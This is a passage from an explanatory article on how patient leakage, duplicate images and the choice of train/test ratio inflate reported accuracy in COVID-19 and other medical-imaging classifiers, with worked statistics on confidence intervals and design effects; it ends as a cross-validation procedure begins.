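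A slice-wise split divides images at random, regardless of patient, while a subject-wise split keeps all of a patient's images on the same side. A very simple classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, shows why this matters. After a slice-wise split of CT scans, the most similar image is usually the next slice of the same patient, so the classifier could approach 100% accuracy without using any sign of COVID-19. After a subject-wise split, it has to match each slice to another patient's, so copying works only if people with the disease look alike in some way. A neural network with millions of weights can do much the same by learning what each training patient looks like. Putting a patient's images on both sides of the split is a form of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model or its designers before the test.

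Changing the ratio of training to test images does not keep each patient's images together. If a share r of the images is randomly assigned to training, then for a test image from a patient with n images, the probability that the training set contains another image from the same patient is 1 − (1 − r)^(n−1). With 80% of images in training, that probability is 80% for a patient with two X-rays, 96% for one with three, and practically 100% for one with 20 CT slices. Even with a 50/50 split, only about two in a million test slices from patients with 20 slices would have no other slice from the same patient in training. An evaluator therefore has to choose patients as the unit of division before setting the ratio.

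X-ray collections have fewer images per patient than CT collections, so splitting them is less likely to put the same patient's images on both sides. It can still happen, since even COVIDx has more COVID-19 images than COVID-19 patients.

### One dataset, three ways of testing

Silva, Luz and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning*, measured the effect on the SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset from São Paulo. The dataset's creators had divided its slices at random and reported an accuracy of 97.4%. Silva and colleagues followed the same protocol with a network from the EfficientNet family, got 99.0%, and suspected that the figure was too high. They then ran 5-fold cross-validation in three ways:

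| Test | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slices | 98.5 ± 0.4 | 98.6 ± 0.6 | 98.4 ± 0.6 |
| Patients kept apart, each slice scored | 86.6 ± 10.1 | 94.8 ± 4.5 | 79.7 ± 20.9 |
| Patients kept apart, slices vote on each patient | 89.6 ± 5.1 | 92.0 ± 10.0 | 77.5 ± 23.3 |

Keeping each patient's images on one side of the split raised the error rate from 1.5% to 13.4%. Sensitivity fell by 4 percentage points and precision by 19, so most of the extra errors were false positives.

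Voting raised accuracy by three points, but this gain is well within the variation between folds. Accuracy per patient is also not directly comparable with accuracy per slice.

The much wider spread under patient splits comes mainly from the small number of patients. The dataset has 2,482 slices, so each fold tests on about 496. *COVID-Nets* (Alshazly, Linse and colleagues, 2021) used a larger version with 4,173 images of 210 people, or about 20 per person. At that rate, a fold of the smaller dataset contains only about 25 patients. A network that misreads one slice of a patient tends to misread the others too, so one unusual patient can move a fold's accuracy by four points.

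For n independent cases and a true accuracy of p, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.985 and n = 496, the formula gives 0.5 percentage points, close to the 0.4 that Silva and colleagues found when they assigned slices to folds at random. Those folds agreed so well because nearly every patient had slices in all of them. With p = 0.866 and n = 25, the formula gives 6.8 points. The observed standard deviation was higher, at 10.1 points, although an estimate from five folds is very rough. Some folds may also have had few COVID-19 patients, which would help explain why precision varied by 21 points.

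The ± 0.4 is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would do on new patients. Albzour (2026) makes the same point in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, using a leukaemia test set of 1,867 cell images from 28 patients. Albzour repeatedly drew 28 patients at random, with replacement, and recalculated the score each time. The 95% interval for the best network's AUROC ran from 0.77 to 0.93, far wider than 1,867 independent images would give.

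A subject-wise split still leaves both sides with images from the same scanners and hospitals. To remove that overlap too, Silva and colleagues trained on the São Paulo slices and tested on COVID-CT, the dataset of images copied from preprints. Accuracy was 59.1% on COVID-CT's training images, 56.2% on its 203 test images and 58.3% on both together. Labelling all 203 test images negative would have given an accuracy of 51.7%.

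A network that Silva and colleagues trained on COVID-CT classified 178 of the same 203 images correctly (87.7%), compared with 114 for the network from São Paulo. The 178 is on the high side because it comes from the best of many configurations, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. Training on COVID-CT and testing on the São Paulo slices gave an accuracy of 45.3%, which, with roughly 120 patients, is within the range expected from tossing a coin. On this dataset, having the same patients in the training and test sets raised accuracy by about 12 points, and training and testing on the same dataset raised it by about another 30.

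### Nine networks in Isfahan

Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images*, ran a similar comparison on far more slices. Their dataset has 83,166 slices of 334 people from a radiology centre in Isfahan, Iran. Of these people, 178 had COVID-19 and 156 were healthy. The group tested nine networks under both kinds of split:

| Network | Accuracy, slice-wise | Accuracy, subject-wise |
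|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| M1-COVID (three convolutional layers) | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| M2-COVID (five convolutional layers) | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| NASNet, pretrained on COVID-19 images | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| VGG16 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| MobileNet | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The last three networks were near chance under either split, so their scores had little room to fall. The other six lost between 22 and 41 points. In the subject-wise test, EfficientNet-B0 classified every slice as negative and was right on 44% of them. About 56% of the slices must therefore have been positive, so classifying every slice as positive would have scored 0.56, only slightly below COVID-Net's 0.60.

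Parsarad and colleagues also plotted the slices of ten randomly chosen people with t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a flat map. Each person's slices formed a separate cluster. In a slice-wise split, most test slices fall in a cluster that the network has already learned.

M1-COVID and M2-COVID are small networks with a few convolutional layers (layers that scan the image with small filters), yet under the slice-wise split they matched COVID-Net at 0.99. On a hard task, a deeper or pretrained network usually gains some accuracy. If a small network does just as well, and both are close to perfect, the test probably contains an easy cue. A slice-wise split provides a very easy one, because a network can match a test slice to neighbouring slices from the same patient in the training set.

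This is only a warning sign, because a dataset can be easy for other reasons. Parsarad and colleagues ran several networks on a later version of COVIDx, in which no patient has images in both the training and test sets. All the networks exceeded 86% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the images were an easy selection. M1-COVID also reached 0.99 on another public dataset that does not identify patients, which they took as evidence of a slice-wise split. But the score would look the same if the two classes had come from different scanners.

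The drop in accuracy is more certain than its size. All the data came from one centre, and the results table gives one accuracy per network and split, with no spread between folds and some inconsistent rows. A slice counted as COVID-19 if it showed ground-glass opacity, a hazy grey patch in the lung, so the networks were trained to detect that sign, not to predict a PCR result. Silva and colleagues' classifier kept 86.6% accuracy on new patients, and the Italian X-ray classifier had 80%, so a drop to 0.60 probably reflects weak training as well as the removal of patient overlap between the training and test sets.

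### How large the effect is in other medical images

Several groups measured the same effect in 2026, some with tighter controls. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used 3,064 brain scans of 233 patients with three kinds of tumour. They made one set of five folds that kept each patient's scans together and another that let them fall in different folds, with the same number of images of each class in every fold. Spreading patients across folds raised the balanced accuracy of four networks by 3.2 to 4.6 points. ResNet-50 rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, cutting its errors by more than two thirds. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy also shrank, from 3.2 points to 0.3, which made its probabilities look more trustworthy.

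The two sets of folds still had different training and test images, so Li and Oluwadare ran a second experiment with fixed test images. They added training slices either from the test patients or from other patients with the same kind of tumour. Slices from the test patients gave an advantage of 0.2 to 5.9 points in all four comparisons, but only one comparison remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one patient also share a scanner and a tumour location, so the experiment could not show that the networks recognised the patients themselves.

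Research in pathology provides more direct evidence that networks pick up patient identity. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify the patient from the features that two pretrained networks compute from microscope slides. It was right 14% of the time with one network and 20% with the other, or 45 and 65 times the rate of guessing. They also found that a published model that answers questions about such slides scored 3 to 8 points higher on patients whose slides had been in its training data, although the groups of unseen patients were small.

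The size of the effect varies a great deal:

- Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, found that putting a patient's two eyes on different sides of the split raised the AUROC by only 1.2 points. Each eye has just one companion, and many of the patients had a disease in one eye only, so copying the companion's label would often be wrong.
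- Albzour found a rise of 3.9 points in AUROC for leukaemia cells. The classifiers in that comparison used fixed features from a pretrained network, which limits how much they can adapt to individual patients.
- Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, trained networks to outline diseased areas in chest CT slices. The Dice score, which is F1 calculated over pixels, was 0.67 with patients mixed and 0.21 with patients apart. All 89 cases in the mixed test set were also in the training set. The separated test set had only ten cases, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

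Ullah and colleagues also cite older experiments in which slice-wise splits of brain MRI inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%. Because the inflation varies, no single correction can convert a slice-wise score into a subject-wise one. The inflation seems to be largest when there are few patients, each patient has many similar images, and all the network's weights are trainable.

### Duplicates and preprocessing

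Copies of a patient's images can also end up on both sides of the split, especially when researchers merge public collections. Some collections reuse Cohen's X-rays, so merging one of them with Cohen's and splitting at random will put some of the same images in both the training and test sets. Even a subject-wise split won't reliably keep copies together if they have different patient numbers.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular brain tumour collection that merges three earlier ones. Of its 1,600 test images, 460 had a near-identical copy in its training set. SARTAJ, one of the three earlier collections, is often used as an "external" test for models trained on the merged collection, even though 83% of SARTAJ's images are in it. After removing the overlap, Vangala and colleagues had only 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images left for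 a real external test.

Removing the 460 duplicates from the test set hardly changed the scores, however. Across nine networks, balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average, and it changed by at most 0.3 points for networks that scored above 90%. This does not make the original test sound, because the networks had already been trained before the duplicates were removed, and the remaining test set still had other slices from training patients. File properties such as image size and compression also distinguished images with tumours from those without, with 95.9% balanced accuracy, because the two classes came from different sources. Patients still need to be separated even when a search finds no duplicates. Li and Oluwadare's brain scans, one of the three merged sources, had no exact duplicates, but mixing patients still added three to five points.

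Preprocessing can also put versions of the same image on both sides of the split. Augmentation creates extra training images by rotating, flipping or brightening existing ones. Suppose a researcher makes five altered copies of every X-ray and then puts a random 80% of all the images into training. The chance that a test image has no other version of itself in training is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Duplicating images of the rarer class to balance the dataset causes the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by splitting first and augmenting only the training images, as Silva and colleagues did in their experiments on COVID-CT.

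Selecting features before the split leaks the test labels, even if the training and test sets share no images. Suppose there are 100 patients, half with COVID-19, and 1,000 random yes-or-no features unrelated to the diagnosis. The features match the diagnosis for 50 patients on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best one matches it for about 66. A researcher who picks that feature using all 100 patients and then sets 20 aside for testing will measure an accuracy of about 66% on those 20, although the feature would be right only half the time on new patients. If the researcher picked the feature using only the 80 training patients, the measured accuracy would be about 50%, which is correct.

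### Making a subject-wise split

The following order avoids all of these leaks:

1. Search the whole collection for duplicates. Exact copies have the same hash, a short code calculated from the pixels. For near-copies, Vangala and colleagues shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and flagged pairs with a correlation of at least 0.98.
2. Group the images by patient. If a duplicate links two patient numbers, merge the two groups.
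3. Assign whole groups to the training, validation and test sets at random, separately for patients with and without COVID-19, so that each set has a similar mix.
4. Compare the number of patients and images per class and per source in each set. Patients can differ widely in how many images they have. If the sets are badly unbalanced, draw again before training any model.
5. Check that no patient number appears in two sets, and repeat the duplicate search across the boundaries.
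6. Publish the list of files and patient numbers in each set.
7. Only then augment, balance or select features, using the training set alone.

The method for finding near-copies should itself be tested. Vangala and colleagues first tried a perceptual hash, a code that summarises the coarse pattern of light and dark in an image. It flagged 93% of the test images in a collection of children's chest X-rays where their other checks found no duplicates. Chest X-rays share much the same coarse pattern, so a method that works on ordinary photographs can fail on them. Looking at the flagged pairs and trying several thresholds helps. In the brain tumour collection, raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.995 only reduced the number of flagged test images from 460 to 432, which suggests that most were true copies.

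Ivchenko's benchmark is a good example to follow for the later steps. Its script groups the slices by case, spreads the sources across the sets, checks for overlap and writes out the lists. It put 70 cases (8,351 slices) in the training set, 9 cases (1,021 slices) in the validation set and 10 cases (1,051 slices) in the test set, or about 80%, 10% and 10% of the slices.

### When patient identity is missing

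Many public collections are folders of images without patient identifiers, though the identifiers can sometimes be found elsewhere. Vangala and colleagues matched images in the merged brain tumour collection to an earlier release that included patient numbers. They could trace only 201 of the 1,600 test images to a patient, but 192 of those had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

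If no earlier release exists, groups of similar images can stand in for patients. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) split the data by patient where the source gave patient numbers and by group of near-identical images where it did not. Two images of one patient can look different enough to land in separate groups, so the paper also repeated the analysis without the test cases most similar to any training image. A large drop in the score after removing such cases would point to leakage.

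Coarser groups are safer. For images copied from publications, an evaluator can keep all figures from one article together, since they often show the same patient. Holding out an entire source also works if it has both classes and shares no images with the other sources. If none of this is possible, the evaluator should report that the images were split individually and present the score as an optimistic estimate.

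### Whether practice has changed

COVID-Net's code already separated patients in 2020, but the practice was far from universal. Parsarad and colleagues list eleven COVID-19 imaging studies and classify nine as slice-wise, meaning they split the data by slice rather than by patient.

Recent studies differ in whether they split images by patient. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes splitting every dataset by patient instead of testing on later scans, which could put the same people on both sides. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) also splits its dental X-rays by patient. But five of the seven earlier leukaemia studies that Albzour compares split images at random, and Vangala and colleagues say that every published split of their brain tumour benchmark was made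 the same way. In pathology, Zhang and colleagues found a benchmark in which 83% of the test patients also appear in its own training set. They also found that several groups kept using a contaminated test set after another group had publicly acknowledged the overlap.

Researchers who build new models now seem more likely to keep each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, but researchers still use old benchmarks with their original splits. A recent publication date or an official test set therefore doesn't guarantee that the training and test sets contain different patients.

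## Choosing the ratio of training to test data

Once each patient's images are all on one side of the split, the evaluator has to decide how many patients to use for training and how many for testing. Training on more data usually gives a better classifier, but it leaves less test data, which makes the score less certain. The single-split systems that Islam and colleagues cover in *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for the Diagnosis of Novel Coronavirus* trained on 40% to 90% of their images, most often 80% or 90%.

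### What each side gains

A learning curve plots a model's error on new cases against the number of training cases. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, by Viering and Loog, discusses evidence that these curves often follow a power law or an exponential. Under a power law, the error is proportional to t^(−β), where t is the number of training cases, so every doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the errors. For neural networks, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports a β between 0.07 and 0.35 in most real applications, so doubling the training data would remove between 5% and 22% of the errors.

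Moving from an 80:20 split to 90:10 adds an eighth to the training data, which removes 1% to 4% of the errors. A classifier with 90% accuracy would improve to between 90.1% and 90.4%. The gain could be larger for a network with only a few dozen training patients, because the exponents used for this estimate come from much bigger datasets.

An accuracy p measured on n independent test patients has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measured accuracies fall within two standard errors of the true value, and halving the standard error requires four times as many patients.

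The next table combines the two effects for an imaginary dataset of 1,000 patients. It assumes that the classifier is 90% accurate after training on 800 of them and that β is 0.35, the value most favourable to extra training data.

| Split | Test patients | True accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) | Typical error for the final model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 500 | 88.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
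| 60:40 | 400 | 88.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 70:30 | 300 | 89.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 80:20 | 200 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 90:10 | 100 | 90.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 95:5 | 50 | 90.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The last column follows an idea from Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*. Researchers often retrain the model on all their data after the test, and others will use this final model. Here it would be 90.8% accurate. The test score differs from that figure partly through chance in the choice of test patients and partly because the tested model had less training data. The last column is the square root of the sum of these two errors squared. Dobbin and Simon also include the variation between models trained on different patients, but found it was generally small.

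Moving from an 80:20 split to 90:10 raises the true accuracy by 0.4 points and the standard error by 0.8 points, so a single test at each ratio has almost no chance of revealing the improvement. A 70:30 split gives the best estimate of the final model's accuracy, and 80:20 is nearly as good. If β were 0.07, more training data would help so little that the best split would be about 40:60.

### Exact intervals for small tests

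If a classifier detects every COVID-19 case in the test set, p is 1 and the standard error formula gives zero, even though the true sensitivity is still uncertain. The exact method instead sets the lower limit at the sensitivity s that would produce a perfect result 2.5% of the time. For n COVID-19 patients, sⁿ = 0.025, so s = 0.025^(1/n).

| COVID-19 patients, all detected | Lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity |
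|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 19 | 82% |
| 31 | 89% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

For sensitivity, n is the number of COVID-19 patients in the test set, not the total number of patients. Islam and colleagues describe a system by Minaee and colleagues that was tested on 3,000 images, of which only 40 showed COVID-19. The system detected all 40, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 91%. Its specificity was 95.6% on the other 2,960 images, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points if those images are independent.

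*CovidAID* (Mangal, Kalia and colleagues, 2020) split its X-rays by patient, and its abstract reports 100% sensitivity for COVID-19. The test set had 654 images, of which 30, from 19 patients, were COVID-19 images. If those 30 images were independent, the true sensitivity could be as low as 88%. Counting the 19 patients instead lowers that to 82%, which would mean missing about one case in six.

The same paper gives a 95% interval of 0.918 to 0.928 for its F1 score, which is much too narrow. Mangal and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 100 test images each, with replacement, and calculated the F1 of each sample. The width of their interval matches the uncertainty in the average of those 100 scores. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero with more samples, even though the number of patients stays the same. For comparison, the classifier's accuracy of 90.5% on 654 images has an interval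 of about ±2.2 points. Albzour uses a better method, which repeatedly redraws as many whole patients as the test set contains and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. COVID-Net's F1 on the same test images was only 0.36, so a wider interval wouldn't change which classifier scored higher, but an interval this narrow would make even a two-point lead look conclusive.

Two smaller tests in the review have very wide intervals. Hemdan and colleagues split 50 X-rays 80:20 and reported 90% accuracy, or nine correct out of ten test images. The interval for that result runs from about 55% to 99.7%. Bukhari and colleagues reported 98.18% accuracy on 55 images, with one mistake, but the true accuracy could be as low as 90%.

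These intervals reflect only chance variation in which patients are in the test set, so they don't account for the fact that CovidAID's images of healthy chests and other pneumonias came from the Kaggle set of children.

### Why slices do not count as patients

The formulas above assume independent cases, and CT slices from one patient are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between being right on one slice and being right on another slice of the same patient. With m slices per patient, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger than for independent slices by a factor known as the design effect:

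Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 represents each slice's own variance and (m − 1)ρ represents its covariance with the patient's other m − 1 slices. The effective sample size is the number of slices divided by the design effect.

Suppose a test set has 500 slices, 20 from each of 25 patients, and the classifier is right on 90% of them:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
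|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 172 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 48 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 6.0 |

With ρ at 0.5, taking 200 slices from each patient instead of 20 would raise the effective sample size only from 48 to 50, while doubling the number of patients would raise it to 95. An 80:20 split of thousands of slices can therefore leave a test set with a very small effective sample size. The score's reliability depends more on the number of patients in the test set than on the number of images.

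The formula assumes that every patient has the same number of slices. When the number varies, resampling whole patients gives a confidence interval without estimating ρ.

### Where 80:20 comes from

Abu-Mostafa's rule of thumb, given in his Caltech lecture slides, is to hold out a fifth of the data. Joseph (2022), in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting*, traces the justification for 80:20 to the Pareto principle. The principle, that about 80% of effects often come from 20% of causes, has no obvious connection with testing a classifier.

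Joseph derives a ratio for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The aim is a measured error that is both low on average and stable from split to split. If γ is the share of data in the test set and p is now the number of weights to estimate, then for large datasets the best γ minimises

2p/(1 − γ) + 2/γ

The first term penalizes estimating p weights from too little training data, and the second penalizes a small test set. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − γ)/γ = √p, so the best ratio of training to test data is √p to 1. This is 50:50 with one weight, 80:20 with 16, and 90:10 with 81. If the study also needs a validation set, applying the rule twice with 16 weights gives 64:16:20 for training, validation and test data.

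*Sample Observed Effects* (2021) cites a similar but older rule, published by Isabelle Guyon in 1997, in which the best validation share shrinks as a model gains adjustable parameters. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the share. This rule applies to the data used for choosing settings, not to the final test data.

Neither rule is easy to apply to a neural network. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so a ratio of √p to 1 would mean one test patient for every 5,000 training patients. Joseph argues that the effective number of parameters in such models could be much smaller, because training methods restrict the weights. But Joseph gives no way to count them for a fine-tuned network, and the paper's theory doesn't cover that case.

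Other mathematical work gives different answers, largely because it has a different goal. Dubbs (2025), in *Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression*, looks for the split that brings the measured error as close as possible to its theoretical value, whether or not the model is good. The earlier *Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory* (2021) has the same aim and, for linear regression, recommends training on about half of a medium-sized dataset. For very large datasets, it recommends that the number of training cases grow as the two-thirds power of the total, so a thousand times more data would need only a hundred times more training cases. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015) reports that in one example with 24 observations, the variance of the estimated error was 24% higher when training on 80% of the data than with the best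 split, and 89% higher when training on 90%.

Dobbin and Simon's study is the closest to the medical case. They simulated classifiers that use gene activity to tell two groups of patients apart, with 50 to 200 patients, and usually found that the best training share was between 40% and 80%. Training on two thirds of the data was close to the best choice when there were at least 100 patients and a classifier trained on all the data was at least 85% accurate. Smaller datasets needed a larger training share, because a classifier needs a certain number of cases to learn anything useful. When the two groups were almost impossible to tell apart, it was best to put nearly all the data in the test set, because more training would not help.

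Dobbin and Simon also applied their method to five real datasets. The best share of data for training ranged from 26% to 63%. Using two thirds instead raised the typical error by at most 0.4 percentage points in four datasets and by 2.2 points in the fifth, so small differences between common ratios matter little. They used linear classifiers and independent patients, so this result may not carry over exactly to neural networks.

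### Experiments that varied the ratio

Singh and colleagues (2020) tried eight training-to-test ratios for a CT classifier, from 20:80 to 90:10, and reported a lead of about two points over competing models. According to Islam and colleagues, the dataset had 150 CT images, half of them showing COVID-19, and 90:10 was the best ratio in most cases. A 90:10 test set would have had 15 images, and each would account for 6.7 points of accuracy, so the lead is equivalent to less than a third of one image. Even at 20:80, with 120 test images, the lead would be equivalent to only two or three images.

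It is also unclear how Singh and colleagues tested the model, because they mention "20.80 cross-validation" in one place and 20-fold cross-validation in another. Twenty folds would mean training on 95% of the images and testing on seven or eight at a time, which is not one of the eight ratios. The review lists an accuracy of 93.25%, a sensitivity of 90.70% and a specificity of 90.72%. These cannot all come from one confusion matrix, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity. The experiment gives no reason to think that 90:10 produced a better classifier.

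Muthuramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-off between training and testing ratio in machine learning*, tested four older methods on brain tumour scans at 50:50 and at almost every ratio from 60:40 to 95:5. They concluded that more training data improved accuracy. Part of the results for logistic regression, one of the four methods, reads:

| Split | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 61:39 | 96.03 |
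| 75:25 | 96.36 |
| 89:11 | 95.86 |
| 90:10 | 98.10 |
| 91:9 | 95.95 |
| 94:6 | 96.21 |
| 95:5 | 99.09 |

At every ratio except 90:10 and 95:5, this method scores between 95.4% and 96.5%, even though the training set grows by more than half between 61:39 and 94:6. One percent more training data cannot plausibly raise accuracy by two points if the next one percent lowers it again. The other methods' scores also jump mostly at round ratios, which suggests that the results at those ratios came from a separate run.

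The paper reports a dataset of 5,000 images from 30 patients. A 95:5 split would leave 250 test images, but no whole number of correct answers out of 250 gives 99.09% accuracy. That figure matches 109 correct out of 110, which fits a dataset of 2,200 images. Muthuramalingam and colleagues used a single random seed, meaning one fixed shuffle of the data, and list this among their limitations. They do not describe splitting by patient, which would have put only one or two people in the test set.

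They also warn that too much training data can cause overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training cases. More training data normally reduces overfitting, but a 95:5 split makes it harder to detect because the test set is smaller.

Bichri, Chergui and Hain (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Train / Test Split Ratio*, used the kind of fine-tuned networks common in COVID-19 papers. They trained three of them on three sets of 1,000 images: strawberry leaves, two-wheeled vehicles and gemstones. Averaging their nine accuracies at each ratio gives:

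| Split | Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest and highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 400 | 97.9 | 96.0 to 99.3 |
| 70:30 | 300 | 98.3 | 97.3 to 99.3 |
| 80:20 | 200 | 98.4 | 96.0 to 99.5 |
| 90:10 | 100 | 98.4 | 94.0 to 100 |

Bichri and colleagues conclude that the networks need more than 70% of the images for training. The average score rises by 0.5 points between 60:40 and 80:20, but the learning-curve exponents above imply that the extra training data would add at most 0.2 points. Beyond 80:20, the average stops rising and the scores vary more. The lowest score and all three perfect scores come from the 90:10 split. A classifier with a true accuracy of 98.4% has a 20% chance of a perfect score on 100 test images, but only about a 0.2% chance on 400.

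The half-point rise is also doubtful because each figure is the best of several runs. If each run used a new random split, the best of five would be too high by roughly 0.7 points at 60:40 and 1.5 points at 90:10. This difference of about 0.8 points is larger than the rise. The bias would be smaller if the runs shared a test set, but the paper does not specify whether they did.

*CCTCOVID* (Marefat, Marefat and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of splitting a later version of COVIDx. Its classifier combines convolutional layers with a transformer, a network design originally developed for language processing.

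| Division | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official training and test sets | 400 | 99.00 |
| Everything pooled and shuffled, 10-fold cross-validation | About 3,090 per fold | 99.22 on average (98.80 to 99.71) |
| Some training images moved to the test set at random | 4,740 | 99.09 |

They added the second and third tests because they considered the official test set too small to be reliable, as it holds only 1.3% of the images, far less than any rule of thumb suggests. But precision depends on the number of test cases, whatever their share of the dataset. The official test set's 396 correct out of 400 gives an interval of 97.5% to 99.7% if the images are independent, which is narrower than most in this field and includes the other two scores.

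The larger tests may also be less trustworthy. COVIDx's official split never puts the same patient in both the training and test sets, but Marefat and colleagues do not mention keeping patients separate when they shuffled the images. They may therefore have replaced a somewhat uncertain score with a biased one. The third test is also hard to reconstruct. The paper describes a test set one tenth the size of the remaining training data, but it reports 4,740 test images and 26,142 training images, which makes the test set 18% of the training set's size. The table labels all of these images as positive, although together they make up the whole dataset.

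The training sets in the three tests differ in size by at most 14%, which would change an error rate of 1% by about 0.05 percentage points. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the value of more training data from the differences in the table. Marefat and colleagues used the highest of the three scores, 99.22%, to compare their system with others.

### Why the best ratio gets too high a score

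Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% at every ratio and the dataset has 150 independent images, as many as Singh and colleagues had. The chance of measuring an accuracy of at least 93% is 14% with a 20:80 split, which leaves 120 images for testing, and 55% with a 90:10 split, which leaves 15. A researcher who tries all the ratios will often find that 90:10 gives the highest accuracy, simply because measured accuracy varies more when the test set is small.

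Choosing the ratio with the best test score also makes the reported accuracy too high. The best of eight independent scores, each with a standard error of four points, is on average 5.7 points above the true value. If the test sets share images, the scores are not independent, and the bias is smaller but still present. Picking the best of many models inflates a score in the same way. A researcher can avoid the bias from choosing a ratio by fixing it before seeing any test results.

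To measure the ratio's effect, a researcher has to repeat the random split many times at each ratio and compare the average results. In the imaginary dataset of 1,000 patients, the gain from 80:20 to 90:10 was 0.4 points, while the difference between the results of one test at each ratio has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Detecting the gain at two standard errors would take more than 300 splits per ratio. Dobbin and Simon used 1,000 splits for each training set size and found that they needed at least that many for a smooth curve. This many splits takes little computation with a simple classifier but a lot with a neural network. Because every split reuses the same patients, the result applies mainly to that dataset.

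*GestaltMML* describes a system that diagnoses rare genetic diseases from photographs of faces and clinical notes. The paper tests ratios from 1:1 to 9:1 with three random seeds each and reports averages and standard deviations. However, it rounds down the number of test images for each disease, so at 9:1 the test set leaves out every disease with fewer than ten images. Repeating the splits doesn't correct for this, and any change in accuracy between ratios could come from the change in which diseases are tested.

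A design that needs less computation keeps the test set fixed and varies only the training set. With 1,000 patients, a researcher could set 300 aside for testing and train on random groups of 100, 200 and 400 of the others, and on all 700, several times for each size. All the models are tested on the same patients, so much of the test noise cancels out when they are compared. The results form a learning curve, which also shows whether collecting data from more patients would be worthwhile.

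### Setting the test size by the precision needed

Instead of starting from a ratio, an evaluator can decide how precise the score has to be and work out the number of test patients from that. For a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the standard error formula gives

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/d²

If the expected sensitivity is 90%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires 138 COVID-19 patients in the test set, and a margin of two points requires 864. The same calculation for specificity gives the required number of patients without COVID-19. If the test images are CT slices, the evaluator should count patients instead of slices or multiply the required sample size by the design effect.

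The first version of COVIDx had 266 COVID-19 patients. An 80:20 split would put 53 of them in the test set, giving sensitivity a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would require more than half of the 266 patients. The test set can include a larger share of the COVID-19 patients than of the other images, because COVIDx has thousands of images without COVID-19 and a small share of them is enough to estimate specificity precisely. Precision and F1 then have to be recalculated for a realistic prevalence.

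Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues took this approach for handwriting recognition in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (1998). For an expected error rate of 1%, they recommend testing on at least 10,000 independent characters. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then at most 1.25 times the measured one, and a difference between two recognisers is significant if it is at least 0.3 times the error rate. They suggest collecting 100 characters from each of 100 writers. But if errors on the same writer's characters have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, and the 10,000 characters give only as much information as about 5,000 independent ones.

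At a 1% error rate, 10,000 characters contain about 100 errors. A classifier with 95% sensitivity would have to be tested on 2,000 COVID-19 patients to miss about 100 of them. That is more than seven times as many patients as COVIDx had in total. The pattern-recognition blog 37steps suggests a less demanding minimum of hundreds of test cases, preferably thousands.

Many COVID-19 datasets are too small for any single split to give both a good classifier and a precise score. Dobbin and Simon think 50 patients are probably too few to split. In their simulations, datasets of that size typically did best with 40 patients for training and 10 for testing, but a classifier that gets all 10 test patients right could still have a true accuracy of only 69%. For such small datasets they recommend resampling methods such as cross-validation, which rotates the test set so that every patient contributes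 to the score.

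## Running cross-validation and reporting its result

A single 80:20 split of 200 patients tests the classifier on 40 of them, while cross-validation tests on all 200. Suppose 60 of the 200 have COVID-19. With k = 5, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Fix the network, its settings and the threshold.
2. Divide the patients at random into five folds of 40.
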